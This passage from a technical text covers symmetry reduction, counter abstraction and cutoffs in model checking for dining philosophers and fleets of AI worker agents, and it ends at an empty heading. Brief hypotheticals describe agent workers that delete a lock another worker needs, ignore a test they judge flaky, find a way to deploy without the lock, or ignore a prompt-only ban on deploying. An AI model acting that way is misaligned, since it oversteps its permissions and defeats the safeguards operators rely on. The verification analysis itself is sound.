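Requiring each philosopher to pick up the lower-numbered fork first removes every symmetry of the ring except the identity. Suppose philosopher 1 sits between forks 1 and 2, philosopher 2 between forks 2 and 3, and so on, with philosopher 5 between forks 5 and 1. Philosopher 4 starts with fork 4, so rotating by one seat would have philosopher 5 start with fork 5, but the rule makes philosopher 5 start with fork 1. Reflections fail too. Fork 1 is the first choice of two philosophers and fork 5 is nobody's first choice, so an automorphism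 must leave both forks in place, and only the identity does. The table is still a ring, but a checker that used its rotations would be using symmetries that the system doesn't have.

The rules of the environment can break the symmetry too. In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), language models played the five philosophers. When all five acted at once, with default instructions and no messages, the share of runs ending in deadlock ranged from 25% (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). These figures count runs that reached the limit of 30 time steps before everyone had eaten enough. Random moves led to deadlock in 13% of runs, fewer than for any of the five models tested, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

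Hasan and BusiReddyGari call this system symmetric because every philosopher has the same options and the ring looks the same after a rotation. But when two philosophers reach for a fork at the same moment, the one with the lower number gets it, so philosopher 1 beats philosopher 5 to the fork they share. Rotating by one seat turns this into philosopher 2 beating philosopher 1, which the rules forbid. A model checker therefore couldn't use the rotations here, even if the five copies of the language model behaved identically.

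### Can a symmetric protocol work at all?

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantage of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic protocol that is both symmetric and fully distributed solves the dining philosophers problem. Herescu and Palamidessi, in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, define these two conditions. In a symmetric system, all philosophers run the same program, and all philosophers and forks start in the same state. In a fully distributed system, the philosophers are the only processes, there is no central memory, and philosophers can interact only through a shared fork.

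Such a protocol must fail under the fair schedule in which the philosophers take one step each, in turn, round after round. They start in the same state, so in the first round they all do the same thing, such as reaching for the left fork. Each fork is to the left of only one philosopher, so nobody interferes with anybody else, and after the round they are all in the same state again. This repeats in every round. Nobody ever eats, because if one philosopher held two forks at the end of a round, all of them would, and that would take twice as many forks as there are.

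A correct protocol has to give up one of the conditions, and the choice affects how much symmetry remains for the checker. Herescu and Palamidessi list several solutions:

- Ordering the forks leaves only the identity, as we have seen.
- Colouring the philosophers alternately yellow and blue, with yellow reaching left first and blue reaching right first, keeps some rotations. With six philosophers, a rotation by two or four seats still works.
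- A central monitor that hands out forks can keep every rotation, provided it doesn't favour particular philosophers.
- A box with one ticket fewer than there are philosophers also keeps every rotation. A philosopher must take a ticket before reaching for a fork, so the full circle of waiting philosophers can't form.

The monitor and the ticket box solutions are not fully distributed, but they keep the philosophers interchangeable. Such solutions will often suit a fleet of AI agents, which may well already have a dispatcher or a lock service.

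The instructions that helped in DPBench work by making the philosophers act differently from one another. Telling even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left first gave no deadlocks in 20 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling all of them to wait a turn or two at random also gave none. With only 20 runs, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. Exchanging messages once before acting left the deadlock rate almost unchanged, at 87%, but exchanging them three times gave no deadlocks in 20 runs, probably because the agents needed several rounds to settle on different roles.

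Randomness is the other way to avoid deadlock, and it keeps the state space symmetric. In Lehmann and Rabin's first algorithm, a philosopher picks the left or right fork at random, waits for it and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first fork down and picks again. Lehmann and Rabin showed that under any fair schedule, if anyone is hungry, then with probability 1 someone eventually eats. Every philosopher picks at random between the same two options, so rotations remain automorphisms. Individual runs become asymmetric, but every rotation of a possible run is also possible.

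An ordinary model checker can't confirm the "probability 1" part, because the runs it checks include the endless one in which every draw goes badly. PRISM, a model checker for systems with random choices, includes the algorithm among its case studies.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the network. Herescu and Palamidessi show that if even one fork in the ring has a third user, a fair but hostile scheduler has some chance of keeping everyone in the ring from ever eating. They propose that philosophers give the forks random numbers and order them by those numbers. A file that three agents can write to is like a fork with a third user, so an engineer can't assume that a protocol designed for pairs will work.

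### Restricting what a program may do with names

An engineer can also get the symmetry from the modelling language, without a graph. Ip and Dill's scalarset is a data type for interchangeable identities. A program may copy a scalarset value, test whether two values are equal, and use a value to look up an entry in a table. It may not add to a value, test which of two values is larger, or name a particular value. If one pass through a loop over all the members changes a variable, no other pass may read or change it, so the order of the passes can't matter.

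These rules work because renaming preserves equality. Two identities i and j are equal exactly when π(i) and π(j) are equal. A program that only tests identities for equality therefore behaves the same way after any renaming, and Ip and Dill prove that every permutation of a scalarset is an automorphism. Renaming can change the result of an order comparison, however, since swapping 1 and 2 turns 1 < 2, which is true, into 2 < 1, which is false.

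Some possible rules for a dispatcher with twelve workers show what the restrictions exclude:

| Rule in the model | What it does with names | Permutations that survive |
|---|---|---|
| A worker may release the lock if it holds it | Tests equality | 479,001,600 |
| Worker 1 may also restart the server | Names one worker | 11! = 39,916,800 |
| The lock passes from each worker to the next, and from 12 to 1 | Adds | 12 |
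| The lock goes to the waiting worker with the lowest number | Compares order | 1 |

A scalarset permits only the first of these rules, even though the second and third leave some symmetry. Miller and colleagues mention a proposed data type called a circularset, which would allow rings. If one worker has special powers, the engineer can put the ordinary workers in a scalarset and model the special one separately. Vanlightly advises recording any special treatment explicitly in the state. If a variable holds the special worker's identity, a permutation moves the special role along with the worker, as with the deployment credential in the previous section's example.

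Other tools have adopted the idea. *Exploiting Symmetry*, a tutorial for the model checker SMV, gives the same rules for SMV's scalarsets, which allow no constants and no comparison except equality. These rules apply to the program that describes the agents, and they don't establish whether a real language model that reads its teammates' names would follow them.

### Who checks that the symmetry is real?

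Murφ, Ip and Dill's checker, relies mostly on its language's rules to ensure that symmetry carries over to the system's behaviour. A model that compares two processor numbers by size breaks the rules for scalarsets, and Miller and colleagues report that violations of these rules can be found in polynomial time. In practice, Murφ has left engineers to check that their models follow the rule for loops.

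Donaldson and Miller's tool, SymmExtractor, needs no declarations of symmetry. It builds the static channel diagram of a model written for the checker SPIN and computes the diagram's automorphisms. To test a permutation, it applies the permutation to the program text, sorts the parts whose order doesn't matter, and compares the result with the original.

Testing all 120 permutations of the email clients would be easy, but testing 12! permutations would not. The tool therefore starts with a few permutations that generate the whole group, such as the swaps of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Because client 3 is blocked, the two swaps that involve it are invalid. The other two generate a group of only four permutations, which does not include the valid swap of 2 and 4.

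To find the remaining valid permutations, the tool divides the 120 permutations into 30 sets of four, called cosets. Two permutations in the same coset differ by one already known to be valid, so either all four are valid or none are, and the tool needs to test only one. Each valid permutation it finds enlarges the known group and reduces the number of cosets left. The final group has 24 members, and Donaldson and Miller prove that this procedure always finds the unique largest valid group. On four other models, the procedure took between 2.5 and 7.5 seconds on a computer of the time and found between 10 and 576 symmetries.

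A later tool, TopSPIN, uses this method and also carries out the reduction. SymmExtractor assumed that all processes exist from the start and never create others, so it would not have handled a fleet whose agents launch subagents.

TLC, the checker for TLA+, lets the user declare that the members of a set are interchangeable, but doesn't check whether this is true, according to its help page *Model Values and Symmetry*. *Understand symmetric set*, a reply on the TLA+ mailing list, likewise describes the declaration as an assertion by the user. PRISM's built-in symmetry reduction has also left this check to the user. A separate tool, GRIP, accepts only a subset of PRISM's language in which every program is symmetric.

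A false declaration of symmetry can hide a bug. Suppose two workers share a lock, but worker 2 can seize it even when worker 1 holds it. The engineer hasn't noticed this and declares the workers interchangeable. The checker chooses representatives by sorting the local states in the order idle, waiting, deploying, so whenever one worker is deploying and the other is waiting, it stores the version in which worker 2 is deploying. Worker 1 obeys the lock, so no bug appears from that state. The bug occurs only when worker 1 is deploying and worker 2 is waiting, and the checker has merged that state with the harmless one. The search ends after five states and reports that the two workers never deploy at once.

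The asymmetry can be hard to see in the text of a specification. The TLA+ operator CHOOSE always picks the same element from the same set. *Symmetry sets*, another message on the mailing list, quotes the documentation's warning that a CHOOSE expression over interchangeable values is not symmetric. An engineer who gives the lock to "CHOOSE a waiting worker" probably means that any of them may get it, but the same worker gets it whenever the same workers are waiting. Writing "there exists a waiting worker that takes the lock" allows every choice and keeps the symmetry.

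### Why tools settle for part of the symmetry

Ideally a tool would find every automorphism of the reachable state space, but this can be as hard as the verification itself. A tool can test the program text instead. Suppose the dispatcher's program contains the safeguard "if two workers are deploying at once, worker 1 rolls back its changes." Because this line singles out worker 1, the test rejects any permutation that moves it. With three workers, two of the six permutations remain.

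If the lock is correct, though, two workers never deploy at once and the safeguard never runs. All six permutations are then automorphisms of the states the system can reach. But to establish this, the tool would have to prove that two workers never deploy at once, which is the property the engineer wants to check.

Practical tools therefore reject any permutation they can't justify from the text. This is safe because the theorem behind the quotient holds for any group of automorphisms, including a small one. Overlooking a real symmetry makes the search longer than necessary, but a tool can verify a false property if the user declares a symmetry that the system doesn't have.

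## How much work does symmetry save?

The number of permutations in the symmetry group G, written |G|, limits the saving. Every state in the orbit of s is π(s) for some permutation π in G, so an orbit has at most |G| members. If the system has |S| states, the quotient has at least |S|/|G|. Symmetry therefore shrinks the search by a factor of at most n! for n interchangeable agents, and at most n for a one-way ring of n agents.

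The saving is often much smaller than a factor of n!. Twelve agents with ten local states each can be in 10¹² combined states. If the agents are interchangeable, these states form 293,930 orbits, far more than the roughly 2,088 you get by dividing by 12!. Swapping two agents in the same local state changes nothing, so states in which agents share a local state have smaller orbits. In a one-way ring, the same twelve agents have more than 83 billion orbits. A ring that is too big to search will usually still be too big after symmetry reduction.

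### The cost of finding representatives

The reduced search differs from an ordinary one in a single step, the third below:

1. Put the representative of the starting state on a list of states to explore.
2. Take a state off the list and compute its successors by the system's ordinary rules.
3. Replace each successor with the representative of its orbit.
4. If the representative is new, check whether it is bad, store it and add it to the list.
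5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

*Automatic Techniques for Detecting and Exploiting Symmetry in Model Checking* (Donaldson, 2007) describes how TopSPIN makes this change to the checker SPIN. Where SPIN's search program would store a state s, TopSPIN has it store rep(s), the representative computed by the function rep. But the search calls rep for every transition, including the many that lead back to a known orbit, so a slow rep can add more time than the smaller search saves.

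The simplest rep applies every permutation in the group and keeps the result that comes first in dictionary order. Power (2012) timed this in *Probabilistic symmetry reduction* on a mutual exclusion model that has one more state than our dispatcher with a correct lock. For ten processes, the ordinary search covered 6,145 states in 0.16 seconds. Trying all 3.6 million permutations cut the states to 22 but took 8,517 seconds, more than two hours. A method that used the structure of the group found the same 22 states in 0.03 seconds.

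When all agents are interchangeable and don't store each other's names, sorting their local states is enough to pick one representative from each set of equivalent states. TopSPIN gets the same effect by swapping pairs of processes. For six processes, it tries the 15 possible swaps, keeps any that gives a state earlier in dictionary order, and repeats until none does. According to *Exact and approximate strategies for symmetry reduction in model checking*, older tools handled only full symmetry because states are so easy to compare in that case.

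Sorting also works for fleets made of several groups of interchangeable agents. With eight coders and four reviewers, the checker sorts the coders and the reviewers separately. If three sub-dispatchers each have four workers, it sorts the workers within each team and then sorts the teams. Donaldson tested a model with this layout, in which three servers each have four clients. Its symmetry group has 82,944 permutations. The full search was not feasible, but TopSPIN finished in 104 seconds after storing 130,348 states.

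When TopSPIN finds no such structure in a group, it tries a few permutations, keeps the best result and stops when the result stops improving. Two states from one orbit may then get different representatives. This is safe because it only makes the checker repeat some work, but it can be wasteful. On a network of 32 nodes joined as a five-dimensional cube, TopSPIN stored 90,442 states this way, compared with the minimum of 3,907. However, it took 946 seconds, compared with 5,241 seconds for trying every permutation.

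### Agents that store each other's names

Sorting is no longer enough when an agent's local state contains the names of other agents. Suppose three workers are each waiting for an answer from another. In one state, 1 waits for 2, 2 for 3 and 3 for 1. In another, 1 waits for 3, 3 for 2 and 2 for 1. Swapping workers 2 and 3 turns one state into the other. But all three workers are waiting in both states, so sorting them by "idle", "waiting" and "deploying" doesn't change their order, and the two states remain different.

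If each worker can keep a list of several teammates, the lists can describe any graph, with an arrow from each worker to everyone on its list. To decide whether two states share an orbit, the checker must then solve the graph isomorphism problem, which is to determine whether two graphs are the same apart from the numbering of their nodes. Good programs solve most instances quickly, but a checker may go through hundreds of thousands of states a second, and running such a program on each state slows it badly.

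SymmSpin, an earlier extension of SPIN, dealt with this in two stages, and Donaldson generalised its method to other symmetry groups. The checker first sorts the agents by everything except the names they store. It then tries only the permutations that keep each agent within the group it is tied with. No permutations are left to try if every agent is in a different local state, but all n! remain if all n agents are alike.

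In Donaldson's email model, clients send messages through a mailer. With five clients, the full search covered about 30 million states in 3,576 seconds. The exact reduction left 265,315 states, about 115 times fewer, where the most possible was 120. Trying every permutation took 253 seconds even in an optimised version, and the two-stage method took 71. Sorting without the second stage stored 19% more states than the exact reduction but took only 40 seconds. An engineer with enough memory may therefore prefer an imperfect reduction.

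The table compares full searches with reduced ones that used a fast rep:

| Model | Permutations | Full search | Reduced search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion, 20 processes | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 12 million states, 511 s | 42 states, 0.04 s | Power |
| Peterson's mutual exclusion protocol, 6 processes | 720 | 45 million states, 2,666 s | 89,850 states, 7 s | Donaldson |
| Resource allocator, two groups of 5 clients | 14,400 | 2.2 million states, 42 s | 8,212 states, 2 s | Donaldson |
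| Three servers with 3 clients each | 1,296 | 25 million states, 4,156 s | 50,396 states, 19 s | Donaldson |

Symmetry saves a factor of about 500 in the Peterson model, fairly close to the limit of 720. In the resource allocator, it saves a factor of only about 270 out of a possible 14,400. A slow rep is again worse than none for the allocator, since trying every permutation took 1,234 seconds and the full search without symmetry reduction took 42.

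### Counting workers instead of listing them

When agents are interchangeable, the checker can work without representatives. If no variable holds an agent's name, two states are in the same orbit exactly when they have the same number of agents in each local state. Counter abstraction rewrites the model to record only these numbers.

For the dispatcher's workers, let I, W and D be the numbers of idle, waiting and deploying workers. The rules become:

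- **Give out a job.** If I is at least 1, subtract 1 from I and add 1 to W.
- **Take the lock.** If W is at least 1 and the lock is free, subtract 1 from W, add 1 to D and mark the lock as taken.
- **Finish.** If D is at least 1, subtract 1 from D, add 1 to I and mark the lock as free.

The property "no two workers deploy at once" becomes "D is never more than 1". The original lock held a worker's name, but the counter model can omit the name because only the deploying worker can hold a correct lock. In a model where the holder could be in any local state, the engineer would record that state instead of the name.

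With 20 workers and three local states, the original model has 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 combinations. The counter model has one for each way of writing 20 as I + W + D. Each way corresponds to a row of 20 stars and two bars, with the bars dividing the stars into three groups. Choosing two of the 22 positions for the bars gives C(22,2) = 231 possibilities. With a correct lock, the search reaches only 41 of them, instead of the 11,534,336 states it reaches without symmetry reduction.

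In general, n workers with l local states have C(n + l − 1, l − 1) possible counts. For a fixed l this grows as a polynomial in n, so extra workers add relatively little work. Doubling the fleet to 40 workers raises the number of counts from 231 to 861, while the number of ordinary combinations rises from 3.5 billion to about 10¹⁹.

Counting is exact only under full symmetry. In a one-way ring of three agents, the arrangements idle–waiting–deploying and idle–deploying–waiting have the same counts, but no rotation turns one into the other. A counter model would merge them and lose their order around the ring.

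### Why memory undoes the saving

If each worker also has ten bits of memory, enough for ten yes-or-no facts about its work, it has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 local states, and 20 workers have about 10⁷⁰ combinations. Counting reduces this to C(3091,20), or about 10⁵¹, which is still too many for any checker to list one by one. The saving is a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸, close to the maximum of 20!, because few combinations put two workers in the same local state.

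The number of counters is also a problem, since the model needs one for each local state. A program with ten lines and seven yes-or-no variables has 1,280 local states, and each additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number. This growth is known as local state explosion. Boom, a checker for programs with many threads, avoids part of the problem by storing only the counters that aren't zero. Twenty workers can occupy at most 20 local states at once, so Boom would store at most 20 of the 3,072 counters.

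Boom's method stores each state more compactly, but it doesn't reduce the number of states. To do that, the engineer has to leave most of the workers' memory out of the model. Suppose only one of the ten facts affects coordination, such as whether the worker's tests have passed. Each worker then has six local states, and 20 workers have C(25,5) = 53,130 possible counts. The model must still allow any action that the omitted facts could lead to, or a proof about the model may not hold for the real fleet.

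### Decision diagrams

Many checkers represent a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram instead of storing each state separately. The diagram is a kind of flowchart that tests the bits of a state in a fixed order and ends in "yes" if the state belongs to the set. A diagram for a very large but regular set can be small, so the number of states is a poor guide to how much memory and time a check needs.

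Combining these diagrams with symmetry is hard because the obvious approach requires a very large diagram of the orbit relation, the set of all pairs (s, t) in which s and t share an orbit. Suppose all the variables of s come before those of t. If two states have different numbers of workers in each local state, some t shares an orbit with one and not the other, so after the variables of s the diagram needs a separate node for every possible set of counts. For 20 interchangeable workers with ten local states each, that is C(29,9) = 10,015,005 nodes at this level alone. Barner and Grumberg, in *Combining Symmetry Reduction and Under-Approximation for Symbolic Model Checking*, cite a proof that the diagram's size is exponential in the number of variables.

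Barner and Grumberg avoid building the full relation by picking representatives during the search and using the symmetries to exclude states equivalent to those already explored. When they tested this in RuleBase, IBM's model checker, it saved time and memory on liveness properties. The results for safety properties were less clear. One method was faster than RuleBase alone, but it needed more memory on small examples and the same amount on larger ones.

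Two tools bring symmetry reduction to PRISM, the checker for systems with random choices. PRISM's own version, PRISM-symm, builds the diagram of the full model and then reduces it, and requires all the symmetric processes to be indistinguishable. Donaldson and Miller took the other route with GRIP, which translates a symmetric program into a program over counters before PRISM builds anything. Power compared both with ordinary PRISM. The times below are for building the model and checking one property, in seconds:

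| Model | States before | States after | PRISM | PRISM-symm | GRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election, 60 processes | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 1,891 | 49 | 15 | 1 |
| Leader election, 140 processes | 6.3 × 10⁶⁶ | 10,011 | 4,077 | 943 | 1 |
| Randomised consensus, 12 processes | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 339,729 | 16,994 | 9 | 7 |
| Rabin's mutual exclusion, 8 processes | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.1 million | 12 | 37 | 63 |

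The leader election figures match the formula for our workers. Sixty processes with three states each have 3⁶⁰ combinations of states, but only C(62,2) = 1,891 possible counts of how many processes are in each state. GRIP does especially well here because the processes are simple. Power notes that PRISM-symm tends to be better with a few complicated processes.

In the last row, symmetry reduction removes more than 99.99% of the states but makes the check slower. PRISM's diagrams already handled the full model well, and the reduction took more time than it saved. Reduction can also make the diagram larger, probably because the remaining states form a less regular set. In tests of PRISM-symm on four randomised algorithms, the diagram for the transition probabilities shrank by more than half in some cases and grew as much as tenfold in others.

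### Can one check cover a fleet of any size?

So far the number of agents has been fixed, but an operator who adds workers when demand rises would prefer one proof that covers every fleet size. Checking each size separately can't provide this, because there are infinitely many sizes and a result for 20 workers does not guarantee the same result for 21. Deciding whether a property holds at every size is the parameterised model checking problem. It is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Namjoshi (2013), in *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces*, credits Apt and Kozen with showing this in 1986, and adds that it holds even if each process has a small, fixed number of states.

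Undecidability can arise even when the agents are copies that the checker needs only to count. Eichler and Jacobs (2026), in *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*, prove this for systems in which all agents can take a step at the same time. Their proof uses a simple kind of computer that has two counters and can increase them, decrease them and test whether they are zero. No algorithm can decide, for every program on such a machine, whether it ever stops. A fleet can imitate the machine as follows:

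1. One agent keeps track of the current line of the program. The number of other agents in local state A is the value of the first counter, and the number in B is the value of the second.
2. To increase a counter, a spare agent moves into A or B. To decrease it, an agent moves out.
3. To test whether the first counter is zero, the fleet acts as if it were. In the same step, any agents still in A must move to a dead end that they can never leave.
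4. When the program stops, a final step checks that no agent is in the dead end. If none is, every test for zero was honest.

If the program stops, its counters have stayed below some finite limit, so a large enough fleet can simulate it and pass the final check. If the program never stops, no fleet can pass. An algorithm that could tell whether any fleet, whatever its size, can pass this check would therefore decide whether the program stops, which is impossible.

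The problem becomes decidable for more restricted systems. Threshold automata describe agents that share totals, such as the number of votes for a proposal, and act when a total reaches a threshold. Eichler and Jacobs's method relies on these totals never decreasing, so a condition such as "at least two thirds have voted" stays true once it becomes true. With k such conditions, the set of permitted steps changes at most k times during a run. A solver can treat the fleet's size as an unknown and use arithmetic to describe the stretches between these changes. Deciding whether a fleet of some size can reach a given kind of state is then NP-complete, which is hard in the worst case but often feasible in practice.

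Eichler and Jacobs also recover decidability for protocols with simultaneous steps if the protocol is layered, meaning that each simultaneous step moves every agent to a later layer or a final resting state. A protocol with m layers has at most m − 1 simultaneous steps, so the solver can write them all out. This would suit a fleet that plans, votes and then deploys once, but it doesn't directly suit our dispatcher, because its lock becomes free again after every deployment.

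### Cutoffs

For some protocols, checking a small fleet is enough because they have a cutoff, a number of agents c such that if the property holds for c agents, it holds for every larger fleet.

The dispatcher with a correct lock has a cutoff of two. Suppose a fleet of 500 could reach a state in which workers 7 and 12 both deploy. If we delete every step taken by the other 498 workers, each remaining step is still possible, because workers 7 and 12 only need the lock to be free, and removing the others can't cause it to be held. This leaves a two-worker run that ends with both deploying. A check of two workers would have found that run, so if the check passes, the rule holds for 500.

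This argument depends on the protocol. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that lets a worker seize the lock from its holder whenever three workers are waiting. Two workers can now deploy at once, but only in a fleet of at least four, since one must hold the lock while three wait. Checks of two or three workers would still pass. The argument fails here because deleting the other workers would leave too few waiting to trigger the rule.

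In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a technique that establishes cutoffs for a class of multi-agent systems. They added it to the model checker MCMAS and tried it on a robotics example. The properties it checks can concern what agents know as well as what they do. But *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that for some classes of systems, the procedure must first test whether a cutoff exists, and it gives no answer if it finds none. The test depends on a step-by-step correspondence between the agents' template and their environment.

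In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) extend the approach to agents that contain neural networks. They consider any number of agents built from one template, in which a neural network interprets what the agent observes and ordinary program code chooses the action. For properties of runs of bounded length, they show that checking an unlimited number of agents reduces to checking abstract systems with a limited number of agents. A language-model agent differs from this template because its network also chooses the actions.

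Memory also makes agents harder to verify. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) studies systems of several agents whose networks carry information from one step to the next. Verifying properties of these systems over runs of unlimited length is undecidable in general. The paper offers procedures that examine runs of bounded length and are either sound or complete, so they may fail to settle some questions.

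### Local symmetry in sparse networks

Rings and grids benefit little from ordinary symmetry reduction, even though every agent in them may have the same surroundings. Namjoshi observes that symmetry usually saves at most a linear factor on such networks. He includes hypercubes in this group, but they benefit more, and the 32-node hypercube that Donaldson tested has 3,840 symmetries. The alternative is to study one agent and its neighbours at a time.

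Take the dining philosophers again, in a version where a hungry philosopher may put a fork back while waiting for another. For each philosopher, the checker keeps a set of local situations, each consisting of the philosopher's own state and the state of the adjacent forks. It builds the sets like this:

1. Start each set with the philosopher's initial situation.
2. Add any situation that the philosopher can reach by a step of their own from one already in the set.
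3. Add any situation that a neighbour's step can produce, provided the two philosophers' situations before the step are in their sets and agree about the forks they share.
4. Repeat until no set grows.

Together, the sets cover every state the system can reach, and possibly some it can't. So if they rule out two neighbours eating at once, this never happens in the real system. The work grows polynomially with the number of philosophers. Namjoshi reports that a simple program checked 3,000 philosophers in about one second, while SPIN ran out of memory at around ten.

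Local symmetry then removes most of the remaining work. Every philosopher on the ring has one neighbour on the left and one on the right, as do those neighbours, and so on around the table. Namjoshi calls any two such positions balanced and shows that balanced philosophers have matching sets, so the checker needs to compute only one set for a ring of any size.

The drawback is that the method can fail to prove a true property. For example, the dispatcher's lock might record only whether it is free or taken. Worker 1 can be deploying while the lock is taken, and so can worker 2. Because the lock has the same value in both situations, the method allows both workers to deploy at once, although the real system never does. If the lock also records who took it, its value differs between the two situations, so the method rules out combining them and the proof succeeds. In the worst case, the engineer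 has to share every worker's full state in this way, and the method becomes an ordinary search again.

*Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2018) extends the method from safety to liveness properties of one agent and its neighbours, such as "a hungry philosopher eventually acquires all adjacent forks". If such a property holds on every path of a representative's local model, it holds for all balanced agents in the full system. The converse can fail because the local model may contain steps that never happen in the full system. The local model and the full system agree exactly when a neighbour's effect on an agent doesn't depend on the neighbour's private state. For networks that grow by repeating a fixed pattern, a few representatives cover every size.

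In a fleet with many small teams, this method could be used to check how each team shares its files. It would not directly cover a rule such as "at most five agents in the whole fleet may hold a deployment credential", because that rule isn't about any one agent's surroundings. Counters can easily express such a rule, provided the agents are interchangeable.

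## Which differences between copies of a model break the symmetry?

Twenty workers that run on the same weights can still differ in their prompts, memories, tools, permissions and names. How a difference affects a check depends on where the engineer records it. Suppose worker 7's prompt contains an extra instruction to delete the lock if another worker seems to have forgotten it.

The engineer can put this difference in the state. Each worker gets a local variable that holds its prompt, and a single rule lets any worker delete the lock if its prompt contains the extra instruction. Swapping workers 7 and 8 moves the instruction to worker 8, which may then do what worker 7 could do before, so the swap still turns every possible step into a possible step.

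The engineer can instead write the difference into the rules, for example "worker 7 may delete the lock". As with the blocked email client, the checker must then drop every permutation that moves worker 7. If the engineer has declared all the workers interchangeable, the checker's answer may be wrong.

The engineer may also leave the difference out of the model, perhaps because nobody compared the prompts. The model then describes 20 workers that always respect the lock. The checker proves that no two workers deploy at once, but the real fleet breaks the rule when worker 7 deletes a lock that another worker still needs. Turning symmetry reduction off wouldn't help, because the full search would explore the same wrong model.

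Recording a difference between copies in the model's state can only make the search longer, but leaving it out can make the result wrong, unless the model already allows every action the difference could lead to (for example, by letting any worker delete the lock at any time).

### What different prompts cost

When prompts never change, we can describe worker i by the pair (pᵢ, ℓᵢ), where pᵢ is its prompt and ℓᵢ is its local state (idle, waiting or deploying). The rules may depend on a worker's prompt, its local state and the lock, but not on its number. A permutation π gives worker π(i) the prompt and local state of worker i, so worker π(i) can now take any step that worker i could take before. Every permutation is therefore an automorphism, provided the state space includes every assignment of prompts to workers.

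The real fleet starts with one particular assignment of prompts to workers, and those prompts never change. Suppose the fleet can reach both s and π(s). In π(s), worker π(i) has worker i's prompt, pᵢ. Worker π(i) must also still have the prompt it started with, so the two prompts are the same. Therefore, π can only exchange workers whose prompts are equal.

The checker therefore counts each group of workers with the same prompt separately. A group of m workers with three local states has C(m + 2, 2) possible counts, and the numbers for different groups multiply. For 20 workers, this gives:

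| Prompts | Worker states after merging |
|---|---|
| One prompt for all 20 workers | 231 |
| One worker with its own prompt, 19 alike | 630 |
| Two prompts, ten workers each | 4,356 |
| Four prompts, five workers each | 194,481 |
| Ten prompts, two workers each | 60,466,176 |
| 20 different prompts | 3,486,784,401 |

These numbers include states that a correct lock makes unreachable. With a correct lock, the search stores 41 states when all 20 workers share one prompt, 341 when there are two prompts with ten workers each, and 11,534,336 when each worker has its own prompt.

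One unusual worker weakens symmetry reduction only slightly, as does splitting the workers into a few roles such as coder and reviewer. But prompt templates often insert a small detail unique to each worker, such as the path of its own folder. If the formal model has to record that detail, symmetry reduction no longer shrinks the state space at all.

Different folder paths need not break the symmetry, because we can swap two workers along with their folders, as with the email clients and their mailboxes. This assumes that each worker treats its path as a mere label. An engineer can confirm this for an ordinary program by reading the code, but a language model has no code that shows how it treats the path.

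### Weights, memory and later training

Two processes count as isomorphic if they have the same rules, so a difference in weights affects the check only if it changes the steps listed in the formal model. Workers that run different versions of a language model can share a type if the engineer gives them the same options. If only one of two workers is allowed to deploy, they need different types even if their weights are identical.

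A fleet can contain several versions, for example while an operator upgrades workers one at a time. If the version affects a worker's options, the engineer can make the version a local variable of each worker and add a rule that any worker may be upgraded. All permutations of the workers remain automorphisms, but with two versions each worker has twice as many local states.

Memory that a worker has at launch acts like a prompt for as long as it lasts. If 20 workers start with 20 different sets of notes, the checker can merge almost nothing at first. But if each worker clears its notes after its first job, the checker can merge the states in which all the notes are gone, just as if the workers had started out identical. As with the deployment credential, the asymmetric start doesn't affect correctness.

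Memory that workers acquire while running makes the copies less alike with every job, but it doesn't break the symmetry, because the symmetry belongs to the rules and different experiences don't change those. Suppose worker 3 discovers that a test often fails for no good reason, and ignores it from then on. Worker 5 would have made the same discovery if the dispatcher had given it the same job, so swapping workers 3 and 5 throughout the run gives another possible run. The acquired memory does leave the checker with many more states to store.

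This argument holds only if the state includes the memory or the model allows the memory's effects. If worker 3 had discovered a way to deploy without the lock, and the model contained no such step, the proof would not cover the real fleet. This would be true even though the fleet was symmetric, since worker 5 could have made the same discovery.

Later training works similarly. If an operator retrains each worker every night on its own day's work, the new weights are a kind of acquired memory, and every worker goes through the same training procedure. But no checker can store billions of weights in a state, so the model must omit them and include options that cover whatever the retrained workers do. If the operator retrains all the workers together on pooled data, they remain identical, but they may all start doing something the model doesn't allow.

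### Tools, permissions and priority

Tools and permissions belong in the communication graph, because they determine what an agent can reach. Suppose 5 of 20 workers have a key to the live server. Only those 5 are connected to the server in the graph, so no automorphism can swap one of them with one of the other 15. This leaves 5! × 15! permutations. If an administrator can hand out keys during a run, the keys belong in the state instead.

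Whether the graph should include a connection between a worker and the server depends on who enforces the permission. If the server rejects requests without a key, a worker that lacks the key has no connection, and the graph should omit it. If the only safeguard is a line in the prompt that tells the worker not to deploy, the graph should include the connection, because the worker can still reach the server and may ignore the instruction.

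Workers can also be identical while the software around them treats them differently. *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* gives the example of a controller that allocates a resource to three identical users, a, b and c. If several users request the resource at once, a goes first, and b and c have equal priority, so only b and c are interchangeable. When all three have requested it, the system has one possible next step, which gives the resource to a, instead of the three it would have without priorities.

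Not every rule about who goes first has this effect. The table applies four rules to our 20 workers, with one prompt and a correct lock:

| Who gets the lock next | Reachable states | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Any waiting worker | 11,534,336 | 41 |
| Whoever has waited longest | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41 |
| Worker 1 if it is waiting, otherwise any waiting worker | 11,534,336 | 98 |
| The waiting worker with the lowest number | 11,534,336 | 11,534,336 |

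A queue adds a huge number of states, because the system has to store the order in which the workers arrived. But the workers can arrive in any order, so a permutation can turn one queue into any other of the same length. After merging, a state only has to record how many workers are in the queue and whether any worker is deploying. A fixed priority order adds no states but removes all the symmetry, so symmetry reduction works much better when priority depends on past events than when it depends on the worker's identity.

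### Random choices

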